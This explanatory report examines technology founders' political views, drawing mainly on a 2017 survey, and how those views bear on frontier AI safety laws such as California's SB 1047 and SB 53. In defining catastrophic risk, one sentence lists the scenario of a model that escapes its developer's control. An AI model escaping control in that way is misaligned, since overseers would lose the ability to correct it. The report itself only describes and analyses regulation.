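# The politics of technology entrepreneurs and their positions on AI regulation

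## Who are technology entrepreneurs, and which AI rules are in dispute?

Technology entrepreneurs are people who found or run technology companies. Their political opinions fit neither American party well. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports on a 2017 survey of about 600 founders and chief executives in the United States. The respondents were liberal on social issues, trade and taxation, but about as wary of business regulation as Republican donors. This combination matters because the group is rich and getting richer. The same researchers found that the share of the 400 wealthiest Americans who made their money mainly in technology tripled over several decades.

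The survey predates the dispute over AI safety laws. Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the White House have taken up rules for the most capable AI systems, and founders and investors have argued about them in public. Their positions may come from a long-standing wariness of regulation, or they may depend more on what each person owns or how dangerous that person believes AI to be.

### Founders, executives, investors, employees and researchers

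The terms "Silicon Valley" and "tech" cover at least five groups, and the same AI law can help one and hurt another.

Founders usually keep a large block of their company's shares, so most of their wealth sits in one firm. A rule that delays the firm's product directly costs the founder money, but the founder may welcome one that binds only a bigger rival. Most founders, though, do not build the most capable AI models. The typical respondent in the 2017 survey ran a company of roughly 100 people. A law aimed at the largest AI developers affects a company like that indirectly, through the price and availability of the models it uses. Its founder may also worry, with some reason, that later laws will cover smaller companies. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that smaller companies' models may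 pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Not all chief executives are founders. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists five executives at a White House meeting that September: Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. The first four co-founded their companies, while Pichai joined Google as an employee. A hired chief executive answers to a board, usually owns a smaller share of the firm, and must still comply with the law. Broockman and his co-authors drew their sample from a database of founders and chief executives, so "founder" in their results covers both.

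Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, largely with money from institutions, and profit if some of those companies grow very large. Because they invest in many companies, they can survive trouble at one, but a rule that makes it expensive to start companies threatens their whole method. An investor who already owns a large stake in a leading AI developer, however, might not mind a rule that keeps newcomers out. Venture capital is also concentrated. According to American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025), nine venture firms accounted for nearly half of all the capital that US funds raised in 2024. A few partners at a few firms can therefore appear to speak for the whole industry.

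Employees earn wages and often hold shares too, which give them the same interest as founders in a high valuation. Early employees can now sell those shares in a secondary market before a company goes public. That market reached $60 billion in 2021, up from $11 billion ten years earlier, according to American Affairs. But employees are also the people most likely to see a danger from the inside, and safety laws can give them protections that founders do not get. SB 53 protects workers who report dangers to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

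AI researchers do and publish technical work on AI. Some work for the companies just described and own shares in them. Most university researchers have no such stake, and they lack computing power and information. Disclosure laws give them some of that information. SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster at the University of California, which would give researchers and startups some computing power. Rules that made companies reluctant to share their models could hurt researchers.

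People frequently move between these groups (founders who sell a company often become investors), so a job title is an imperfect guide to a person's interests.

### Predispositions, and two questions that look like one

A political predisposition is a lasting value or attitude, such as trust in markets, that shapes a person's views on many separate policies. For example, florists tend to raise their prices before Valentine's Day. Some people think this is fair because more buyers want the same roses, while others think it takes advantage of buyers. Hardly anyone has a policy on the flower trade, so these reactions must come from a more general attitude, which will probably produce the same reaction when a taxi app raises its fares in a rainstorm. Broockman and Malhotra told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that they asked survey respondents about both cases because the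 technology industry has a stake in the taxi app but not in the roses.

To explain how an industry develops its own politics, they argue that predispositions last through adulthood and guide choices outside politics, including the choice of a career. An industry therefore attracts people who already resemble one another, and working in it may make them more alike. Each predisposition shapes views on a different area of policy. Someone who dislikes rigid authority will lean liberal on social questions, but will lean conservative on business regulation if they also admire entrepreneurs. The resulting mix of views need not match a party platform.

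Regulation and redistribution are the two parts of the bundle that people most often confuse. Regulation means government rules on what businesses may do, how they treat workers and what they may sell. Redistribution means taxing some people to pay for benefits or services for others. The government might help an Uber driver who has no health insurance by ordering Uber to treat its drivers as employees, with the protections that employees have. Or it might help by leaving Uber's contracts alone, taxing the wealthy and paying for everyone's health care. A voter can want both, neither or just one, which is why Broockman and colleagues measured the two on separate scales. In the interview with Gelfand, Malhotra said the founders' approach was to let markets operate and "redistribute income after the fact".

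Frontier safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for, test for, disclose or answer for catastrophic risks. These rules are entirely a matter of regulation, so a founder's willingness to pay higher taxes is poor evidence of whether they would accept a government test of a new model.

### Libertarian, liberal, or "The Californian Ideology"

Silicon Valley's leaders are usually described either as libertarians who want the state out of the way of people who build things, or as liberals much like other well-off Democrats on the coasts. Both descriptions have some basis. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked their visitors to lobby Congress against the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have made the companies liable for hosting material that infringed copyright, and support for the bill collapsed. Yet over the decades before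 the 2017 survey, both technology workers and the richest technology entrepreneurs gave more money to Democrats than to Republicans.

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the classic statement of this mixture and predates both episodes. It describes a creed that joined the "free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, thought the combination needed explaining because the two sides, whose heirs were by then reading the same magazines, had once been enemies. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters at People's Park in Berkeley, and one man died.

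On this account, they were united by technological determinism, the belief that new technology would produce the good society more or less by itself. Some radicals of the 1960s had expected electronic media to dissolve the power of big business and big government and create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak freely. From the 1970s, writers on the right expected the technology to create an electronic marketplace in which entrepreneurs moved too fast for regulators. Believers did not have to choose between these futures, because the technology was supposed to deliver both. Barbrook and Cameron judged that by 1995 the market version was winning, citing *Wired* magazine's enthusiasm for the Republican leader Newt Gingrich. They also thought the creed rested on bad history. The federal government and the universities had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years, and defence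 contracts had built up much of California's technology industry.

The essay is a polemic with thin evidence. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and online material. The essay is therefore better evidence of what the industry's publicists were writing than of what its founders thought. The believers it describes are mainly a "virtual class" of engineers, programmers and game developers rather than founders. They are well paid and fairly independent but work on short contracts, and each could imagine becoming an entrepreneur one day.

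The media historian Fred Turner observed that scholars have mostly explained such beliefs either as the utopian hopes that every new technology breeds or as a self-serving ideology of the virtual class. In American Affairs, a writer who identifies with the industry rejects the libertarian label, arguing that technologists want fewer rules for the sake of faster progress, have no particular attachment to liberty as such, and want "a government that can do things". This is an insider's defence, but it fits a fact that Barbrook and Cameron's 1995 essay leaves out. The founders who answered the survey in 2017 mostly wanted to tax the rich and spend more on the poor, whereas the market enthusiasts in the essay overlooked Gingrich's cuts to welfare.

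### What counts as a frontier model, and as a catastrophe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use proxies such as the cost of training, the computing power used in training, or the developer's income. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. SB 53 has lighter duties for developers that make less than $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes New York's RAISE Act as applying only to large developers, like the two California measures.

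All of these stand-ins measure size rather than danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote, in a message quoted by The Hill, that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

Catastrophic risk usually means the chance that AI causes mass deaths or comparable damage, up to human extinction. The legal threshold in California's SB 53 is much lower than the phrase suggests. It is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. The scenarios covered include a model that helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,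 or escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

At the other end of the range, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two people who both say they take catastrophic risk seriously can have in mind events that differ in scale by a factor of a hundred million.

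### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure rules require a company to tell the government or the public what it is doing. SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind. Its four main duties are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standard for the plans and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they managed the risks. The pressure to write a good plan comes from readers, who can see if it is weak. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports, according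 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Testing rules require someone to check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and it matters a great deal who does the checking. SB 1047 would have required safety tests before a powerful model's release. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called Illinois SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Testing can also be voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

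Liability rules make a developer legally responsible, usually through damages, for harm its model helps to cause. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes SB 1047 as also imposing a form of liability on developers, with the aim of preventing "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under a pure liability rule, officials need not specify how to make a model safe. The company decides that itself, knowing what a mistake could cost. Founders and investors have an obvious reason to dislike this, since nobody can know the maximum damages in advance and paying them would reduce the value of their shares.

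Under licensing, the government can block a model. Either the developer must get permission before training or releasing it, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine, or an official can stop a model judged too dangerous. A testing requirement becomes licensing if a model that fails the test cannot be released. If the rules require only disclosure, the company still decides whether to release the model.

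The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, borrows from the first two kinds, though it is not a law. In the one-page document, six companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", by Basu's account, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. On the same day, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

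### Timeline

- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a testing and liability bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs California's SB 53, a disclosure law.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which adds independent audits.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act, a disclosure law, is due to take effect.

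## What do surveys show technology founders believe?

The best evidence on what founders believe comes from a survey that David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra conducted in the last week of February 2017, a month after Donald Trump first took office and more than eight years before SB 53. The other polls of founders, nearly all of them Ferenstein's, are smaller and rougher. The popular claim that founders expect technology to solve social problems depends mostly on those polls.

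### How the 2017 survey worked

Rich people are hard to survey because few good lists of them exist and they seldom reply. Broockman and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people behind them. They ran small trial surveys on some of the sample to form predictions, then registered those predictions and their planned tests before collecting the main data. When researchers compare half a dozen groups on dozens of questions, some striking difference will turn up by chance, and registering predictions makes it harder to invent a theory for it afterwards.

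The main survey went to 4,245 people who had not taken part in the trials, and 691 replied, a response rate of 16%. Excluding the 88 respondents who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States left 603.

To compare the founders with other groups, the researchers put the same questions to two other samples in the same week. One was 1,152 political donors, out of 16,400 approached, with extra weight on the top 1% of givers. The other was 1,636 members of the public, chosen to match the country on education, gender, race and party. Because all three groups answered at about the same time, news that broke between surveys cannot explain the differences between them.

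Most of the founders were well off but not famous. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital, and most respondents reported a net worth above $1 million. That put them in roughly the top 4% of American adults by wealth, though they were far less wealthy than Mark Zuckerberg.

### Four scales from 0 to 1

The researchers sorted their policy questions into four areas. They scored every answer from 0, the most conservative option, to 1, the most liberal. A person's score in each area is the average of their answers to its questions, leaving out any "don't know".

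- Social issues: same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control and the death penalty.
- Globalism: free trade agreements, whether trade deals should put American jobs first, immigration, and how much attention to pay to problems overseas.
- Redistribution: universal health care, programmes for the poorest, federal spending on the poor, and taxes on incomes above $250,000 and above $1 million.
- Regulation: whether to regulate Uber like taxis, whether to treat gig workers like regular employees, whether it is too hard to fire people, whether regulation of business does more harm than good, and how far to regulate drones, self-driving cars and internet companies.

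In the first three areas, founders resembled Democrats, often unusually liberal ones. In 2016, 75.2% had backed Hillary Clinton and 8.8% Donald Trump. Nearly all (96%) supported same-sex marriage, 82% supported gun control, and 67% opposed the death penalty. Free trade agreements had 87% support, and 56% of founders wanted more immigration, 15 points more than among Democrats in the general public. On trade policy, 44% thought the well-being of people abroad should come before that of Americans.

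Contrary to the usual picture of the rich, most founders surveyed supported redistributive policies that would cost many of them money. Higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year had the support of 83%, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 6% wanted the federal government to spend less on the poor. Founders could say they supported higher taxes without having to pay them. But when founders in one of the trial surveys had to pick the three policy areas that mattered most to them, they chose education, health care, infrastructure and the environment more often than the general public did, and if anything chose taxes less often. People who privately cared most about keeping their money would probably have chosen differently.

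### What "conservative on regulation" covers

On regulation, the founders were closer to Republicans than to Democrats. They scored 0.15 points more conservative on the regulation scale than Republicans in the general public, and within 0.05 points of Republican donors. Their widest gaps with Democrats were on labour. About 82% of founders thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, 50 points more than in the Democratic groups, most of whom wanted firing to be harder. 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors. 70% of founders opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

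Outside labour issues, founders' views on regulation are milder than their overall score suggests. When asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, founders averaged 2.61 on a four-point scale of agreement with a midpoint of 2.5. Democrats in the public averaged almost the same, at 2.58. Democratic donors were the outliers at 1.67, favouring regulation much more than their party's voters do.

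The questions about particular technologies come closest to the later disputes over AI. The researchers asked whether regulation of drones, self-driving cars and internet data should increase, stay the same or decrease. The regression that Broockman and colleagues report implies that founders averaged about 0.35 and the Democratic groups about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means more regulation, 0.5 the same amount and 1 less. Founders were therefore warier than Democrats of regulating new technology, but more of their answers favoured adding rules than cutting them. Founders scored as conservative as Republican donors on regulation in large part because of their views on hiring, firing and unions, so that score doesn't mean they wanted drones and driverless cars left alone.

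### Redistribute, but do not tightly regulate

Averages can also make a group look liberal on taxes and conservative on regulation when half its members are ordinary Democrats, half are ordinary Republicans, and no one holds both views. The researchers therefore asked people which of four statements came closest to their view. Each statement combined a position for or against tight regulation of business with one for or against taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

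| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly regulate, redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Do not tightly regulate, redistribute | **60.1%** | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Tightly regulate, do not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
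| Do not tightly regulate, do not redistribute | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

A clear majority of founders held this mixture of views. No other group in the table comes near 60%, and the only other sample in which a majority chose this option was of Stanford computer science students. The millionaires' column is less certain because it covers only about 70 people (4.4% of the public sample), but the two donor columns each cover hundreds. Donors who want to tax the rich mostly want to regulate business tightly too, and those who oppose one mostly oppose the other. Across all the comparison groups, a group's average score on redistribution almost perfectly predicts its score on regulation, but founders don't fit this pattern.

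Because the question uses the word "tightly", a founder who thinks companies need moderate regulation has to choose "do not tightly regulate", the same answer as a founder who would abolish most regulation. The question can establish that founders differ from Democratic donors, but not how much regulation founders would accept.

### Neither "libertarian" nor "liberal"

On economic policy, the labels "libertarian" and "liberal" each fit fewer than one in five founders. The bottom row of the table shows the 19.3% who are libertarian in the economic sense, meaning they want little regulation and little redistribution. They are only about a third as numerous as the founders who favor redistribution without tight regulation. Another 17.9% hold the standard liberal position, which favors both tight regulation and redistribution.

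The researchers also tested whether founders were libertarian by asking respondents if they would like to live in a society whose government provided only national defence and policing, so that everyone was free to earn what they could. Among founders, 23.5% agreed, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors. Malhotra (2023) later summarised this result in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, writing that over 75% of founders "explicitly rejected libertarian ideology".

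This infers too much from the question. Among Democrats in the general public, 43.8% agreed with the same description of a minimal state, although 90% of them also chose one of the two options in the table that tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes. Many Democrats evidently agreed with both. Perhaps they liked the idea of being left alone to earn a living and did not consider what such a government would stop paying for. The four-way choice is better evidence that most founders are not libertarians, because it required people to take a position on taxes and regulation together.

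Malhotra used the word "liberaltarian" for this mixture. In the 2020 interview with Gelfand he attributed it to "some people", but by 2023 he was using it as his and his co-authors' own name for the ideology. Readers tend to take it to mean "socially liberal libertarian", which is a more familiar type. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021), a study of the richest people in technology, describes liberaltarians as socially liberal but hostile to regulation and unions, which leaves out the unusual part, their support for higher taxes. (Hilke Brockmann is a different person from David Broockman.) The label also doesn't fit the four founders in ten who picked some other combination.

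Malhotra acknowledges that he chose to examine founders' positions on issues that already divided the two parties. Barbrook and Cameron had instead studied Silicon Valley's ideology in the 1990s by reading its influential thinkers. That method turns up many exotic ideas, but it is unclear how many people hold them or whether they affect any policy. Malhotra's approach suits his question of how a rich new group might push the Democratic Party, but it has little to offer on subjects where the parties had not yet taken sides, such as the safety of advanced AI in 2017.

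### Do founders think technology solves social problems?

Ferenstein argued in the Brookings Institution's *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that founders' positions on schools, trade, unions and taxes all followed from "a radical optimism in the future". In his account, they believe change nearly always improves things in the end, so unions and rules that slow it down do harm, while education, immigration and research speed it up and deserve public money. If he is right, this optimism would also give founders less reason to accept precautions on AI.

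The 2017 survey offers only indirect evidence that founders are optimistic about technology. None of its four policy scales includes a question about optimism or about what technology can fix. Ferenstein relied on interviews with dozens of founders and on answers to questions about other topics. For example, 80% of founders said they would put economic growth ahead of policies that made people more equal but held growth back, but a person can prefer growth and still be pessimistic about technology. Ferenstein conceded that the founders might simply be opportunists who opposed whatever hurt their profits, though he thought this less likely.

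Ferenstein's earlier polls did ask about optimism. In 2015 he surveyed 129 founders and 595 Americans, and in February 2016 he described the results in a Brookings Institution talk, *Silicon Valley's Influence on the Democratic Party*. A later City Journal account, apparently of the same poll, gives a final sample of 147. Most respondents believed that "change over the long run is inherently positive". Comparing founders with other Americans was a good idea, but the founder sample is weak. Ferenstein emailed thousands of people chosen at random from the Crunchbase list, so the response rate must have been well under 10%, and he then added a few billionaires and well-known founders whom he contacted directly.

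Estimates of party membership show how unreliable a sample like this can be. Ferenstein reported in The Daily Beast that only 3% of founders identified as Republicans. The 2017 survey, drawing on the same database about a year later, found 14.1%. Part of the gap may exist because the later survey also counted people who only leaned towards a party. Even so, a nearly fivefold difference on something as simple as party membership is reason to doubt the answers to vaguer questions about the nature of change.

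Ferenstein came closest to measuring founders' faith in solutions when he asked them whether there were any problems that great education alone could not solve. He reported the results in The Guardian's *Silicon Valley's new politics of optimism, radical idealism and bizarre loyalties* (2015). Nearly all the founders replied that education could solve all or most problems, from violence to political partisanship. He took this as a sign that they regard information as a cure for nearly everything. He may be right, but education is not technology, and many schoolteachers who dislike Silicon Valley might have given the same answer. The Humanist's *More Humanist than Libertarian* went well beyond what the respondents had said when it summarised the founders' worldview as a belief that all change is good, so no regulation should hold technology back.

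The same founders did not expect technology to solve inequality. Ferenstein added some questions about it late in the poll, and only 12 to 14 people answered them, so the numbers are anecdotal. All of them thought that an economy which paid people exactly what they contributed would be very unequal. About eight of the twelve who gave a figure expected the top tenth to receive at least half of all income. The remedy Ferenstein heard repeatedly in his interviews was cash payments from the government. Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, told him in City Journal that a universal basic income would let more people do creative work, and that taxes, largely on the very successful, would have to pay for it. This support for redistribution fits the pattern of the 2017 survey.

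The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), which Ferenstein wrote with Garrett Johnson for the advocacy groups Lincoln Network and CALinnovates, asked founders directly about a risky technology, self-driving cars. It found that 73% wanted the government to err on the side of innovation. However, the question offered a choice between a riskier but quicker strategy and "being overly cautious", wording that is loaded against caution. The report is labelled preliminary and gives neither a sample size nor a response rate. It also found that 100% of participants believed in the concept of charter schools (public schools run with more independence and often without unions), which suggests a small or unusual sample.

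Founders in the survey were split on whether the government should be able to restrict or ban a technology, but more of them supported risky products if companies had to explain the risks. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration stopped 23andMe from telling customers what their genes implied about their risk of disease. Of the founders polled, 72% wanted Congress to override the agency, and 86% thought consumers should have the information if the company had to explain how uncertain it was. Support for letting people work as independent contractors rose from 65% to 80% when the question added that companies would help workers understand their likely pay and risks. If the pattern is real, founders would mind a disclosure rule much less than a licensing requirement. Informed consent works for a genetic test because the customer bears the consequences, but it is a poor model for accidents that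 kill people who never used the product.

Two other groups of researchers studied what technology leaders had already said in public, which avoided the difficulty of getting founders to answer questions. Nachtwey and Seidl (2020), in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, looked for "solutionism", the belief that inventive entrepreneurs with the right technology are the best hope for fixing social problems. They sorted a set of documents by hand by the moral ideas in them, trained an algorithm on the results, and used the algorithm to estimate how common each idea was in three large collections of text. According to the University of Basel's *Improving the world a la Silicon Valley*, which describes the published version, solutionism was the most important theme among the West Coast technology elite, was spreading in *Wired*, and appeared only slightly in the *Harvard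 Business Review*.

Brockmann and colleagues started with the 100 richest people in technology on the Forbes list of August 2017. Thirty of them had verified English-language Twitter accounts, which yielded 49,790 tweets, and many had also written mission statements for their foundations or letters pledging to give away their fortunes. These people wrote in more meritocratic terms than ordinary American Twitter users did. They often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other extremely rich people did.

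The two results differ, probably because they use different comparisons. Technology leaders sound like missionaries compared with a management journal, but ordinary compared with other billionaires, who also have foundations and reputations to look after. Both results rest on public statements by people with products to sell and staff to recruit. Nachtwey and Seidl think that most of the belief is sincere, but they add that most companies chose profit when the two conflicted. So there is good evidence that technology leaders talk as if technology will solve social problems, but only thin evidence about how many founders believe it.

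### Whom and what the surveys missed

The 2017 survey is by far the strongest of these sources, but it also has gaps. Founders whose companies had shut down were less likely to answer, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. This could bias the results if failure changes a person's opinion of markets. Broockman and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for this and other known differences, and the results stayed the same. But 84% of the people they approached did not reply, and reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Campaign contributions give the survey some support, since they also show technology entrepreneurs favouring Democrats, but they reveal little about what donors think of gig work or drones.

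The sample also includes few, if any, of the people who later mattered most in the disputes over AI. A random sample of thousands of founders will include hardly any billionaires, and the researchers drew this one from a list made in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The sample also excluded investors who had never founded or run a company. The richest founders might share the typical founder's views, but nobody has surveyed enough of them to find out.

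The survey evidence is also old, which is a particular problem for the findings on optimism. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that technology leaders have since taken up a harsher techno-optimism, which treats "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies. In 2023, Malhotra suspected that founders had moved right on some newer issues, but said he had no survey evidence for it.

None of the published results from these surveys covers catastrophic risk from AI, safety tests before a model's release, or liability for the harm a model does. The closest questions are about self-driving cars. A faulty car kills a few people at a time, and investigators can study the crash and change the rules before many more cars are on the road. A founder could reasonably want the government to tolerate that kind of risk and still want strict rules for a technology that might kill millions of people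 in one accident.

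## Do founders oppose regulation from conviction or from self-interest?

Founders usually make more money when governments leave their companies alone, so self-interest is the obvious explanation for their dislike of regulation. Broockman and colleagues accept that this is partly right. In *Tech entrepreneurs don’t fit the profile of libertarians*, Broockman told Dolan (2018) that "self-interest surely drives economic elites", but argued that their beliefs and values do too.

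The two motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same position. A founder who does not want the government to regulate Uber like a taxi company might believe in free markets, or might worry that regulators will target other apps next. The researchers therefore asked about florists and other cases outside the technology industry as well as Uber. Founders who defend florists as readily as Uber probably believe what they say.

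This approach has a weakness in nearly all the tests. Founders have interests not only as technologists but also as owners and employers, and business owners outside technology, such as florists, share those latter interests.

### Wealth, education and location

Broockman and colleagues first checked whether founders oppose regulation simply because they are rich, well educated or Californian. They reversed the regulation scale so that 0 means the least opposition to regulation and 1 the most. Founders averaged 0.60 and Democrats in the general public 0.36. Millionaires in the general public averaged only 0.40, so wealth alone does not explain the founders' views. Adjusting for education, gender, age and income narrowed the gap between founders and Democrats from 0.24 to 0.20. When they compared founders only with Democrats in the same zip code, the gap was about 0.25, although that estimate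 is much less precise.

Something else about founders, or about their work, must explain the rest. The researchers suggest a favourable view of markets and entrepreneurs. In one question, they asked whether entrepreneurs and other people with new ideas get too much credit compared with ordinary people who work hard. Founders disagreed that they do much more than Democrats or Republicans in the public did, and about as much as Republican donors. This is unsurprising, since the question is about people like them.

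In the general public, people who think highly of entrepreneurs tend to oppose regulation, but the link is modest. Founders' higher opinion of entrepreneurs would account for only about a quarter of the gap between founders and Democrats on regulation, according to the larger of two estimates that Broockman and colleagues report. The real share could well be larger, because a single question measures an attitude crudely. The main evidence that founders oppose regulation from conviction comes from the experiments.

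### Surge pricing and florists

In the pricing experiment, the researchers asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high. They asked the other half about florists who raise prices on a holiday, a question taken from a 1990 comparison of Soviet and American attitudes to free markets. Nobody answered both questions, so a founder who had just defended Uber could not defend the florists just to look consistent.

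Among founders, 93% called Uber's surge pricing fair and 96% said the same of florists' holiday prices. The general public was much less likely to agree. Among Democrats, 43% called Uber's pricing fair and 38% called the florists' prices fair, compared with 51% and 42% of Republicans.

Founders also approve of surge pricing for roses, which rules out the simplest self-interested explanation, that they approve of it because Uber is a technology company. Founders who identified as Democrats answered almost the same way (91% and 95%), so a Republican minority in the sample does not explain the result.

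But people can think a price is fair without opposing regulation. Democratic donors supported regulation most strongly of all the groups surveyed, and 79% of them also called the florists' holiday prices fair. Broockman told Dolan that founders' scepticism about regulation "shows up just as strongly when we ask them about florists". The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because the question about florists does not mention regulation. It shows that founders accept market pricing as a general principle, which is only one of several possible reasons for disliking regulators.

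### Technology, drugs and banks

In a second experiment, the researchers asked about regulation directly. They took the statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good, and for some respondents randomly replaced "business" with the technology, pharmaceutical or financial industry. The regressions in Broockman and colleagues imply these averages on the four-point scale of agreement (midpoint 2.5):

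| Industry named | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("business") | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| Technology | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |
| Finance | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |

Founders think regulation does more harm in technology than in business generally, by 0.28 points. This gap alone is weak evidence of self-interest, because Democrats in the public show a gap of 0.19 points in the same direction and Democratic donors one of 0.46, and the founders' gap is not reliably different from either. Founders' answers about finance and technology differ by 0.78 points, and so do those of Democratic donors, most of whom presumably have no technology company to protect.

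So there is little sign that founders make an exception for their own industry. Founders and donors could still have given similar answers for different reasons. In early 2017, a founder might have favored light regulation of technology because they sold its products, while a donor might have favored it because they liked using them.

The bottom two rows fit less well with the theory that founders oppose regulation on principle, since such founders would also object to regulating banks and drug companies. When the statement named either industry, founders on average disagreed that regulation does more harm than good. If anything, they were less hostile to regulating those industries than ordinary Democrats were. Their drop for finance was larger than the Democrats' by more than chance would easily explain, and their drop for pharmaceuticals narrowly missed the usual statistical threshold.

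These averages are imprecise, since only about 110 founders answered each version. The pattern is still plausible, because less than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, even people with little hostility to markets could think that banks needed supervision.

### More rules or fewer

At a peer reviewer's suggestion, the researchers also compared answers about regulating drones, self-driving cars and internet data with answers to the same question about finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. They had not registered this comparison in advance. Higher scores mean more opposition to regulation.

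| | Non-technology | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats (donors and public together) | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| Founders | 0.283 | 0.348 |

Founders were warier than Democrats of regulating technology, by 0.095 points. The gap was almost nine-tenths as large, at 0.083 points, for banks, insurers and oil companies, where founders have no special stake. Founders' wish to protect their own industry could explain at most the remaining 0.012 points, which is small enough to be chance.

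This seems to contradict the wording experiment, in which founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating finance. The likely reason is that the comparison here combines Democratic donors with Democrats in the public. The donors favour regulation so strongly that they lower the group's average opposition to it, and the founders might look much less unusual beside ordinary Democrats alone. The questions also differ, so a person could consistently answer that bank regulation does more good than harm and that there is already enough of it.

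Answers vary much more between individuals than between groups. Whether a respondent is a founder or a Democrat, and whether the product is technological, together explain less than 2% of the variation.

### Unions and government programmes

Self-interest is hardest to rule out as an explanation for founders' views on labour, because nearly every founder employs people. To try to separate it from conviction, the researchers randomly asked some founders about private-sector unions and others about public-sector unions. Unions of teachers or city clerks cannot organise a founder's staff, so founders have less reason to oppose them out of self-interest. Yet 72% of those asked about public-sector unions wanted them to lose influence, close to the 76% among those asked about private-sector unions.

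The result rules out the idea that founders object to unions only in their own companies, but it is weaker evidence that they believe in free markets on principle. Public-sector unions also help elect politicians, who may then pass labour laws that apply to everyone. A founder could dislike teachers' unions for that reason, or because of their views on schools.

Founders also doubted the government's competence. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it generally does a good job of running social programmes for the poor. They preferred privately run programmes to government-run ones by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, about the same as Republicans in the general public. So founders who want the state to pay for help do not necessarily want it to provide the help. Most founders have no financial stake in who runs a food programme, so their answers are decent evidence of a real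 belief.

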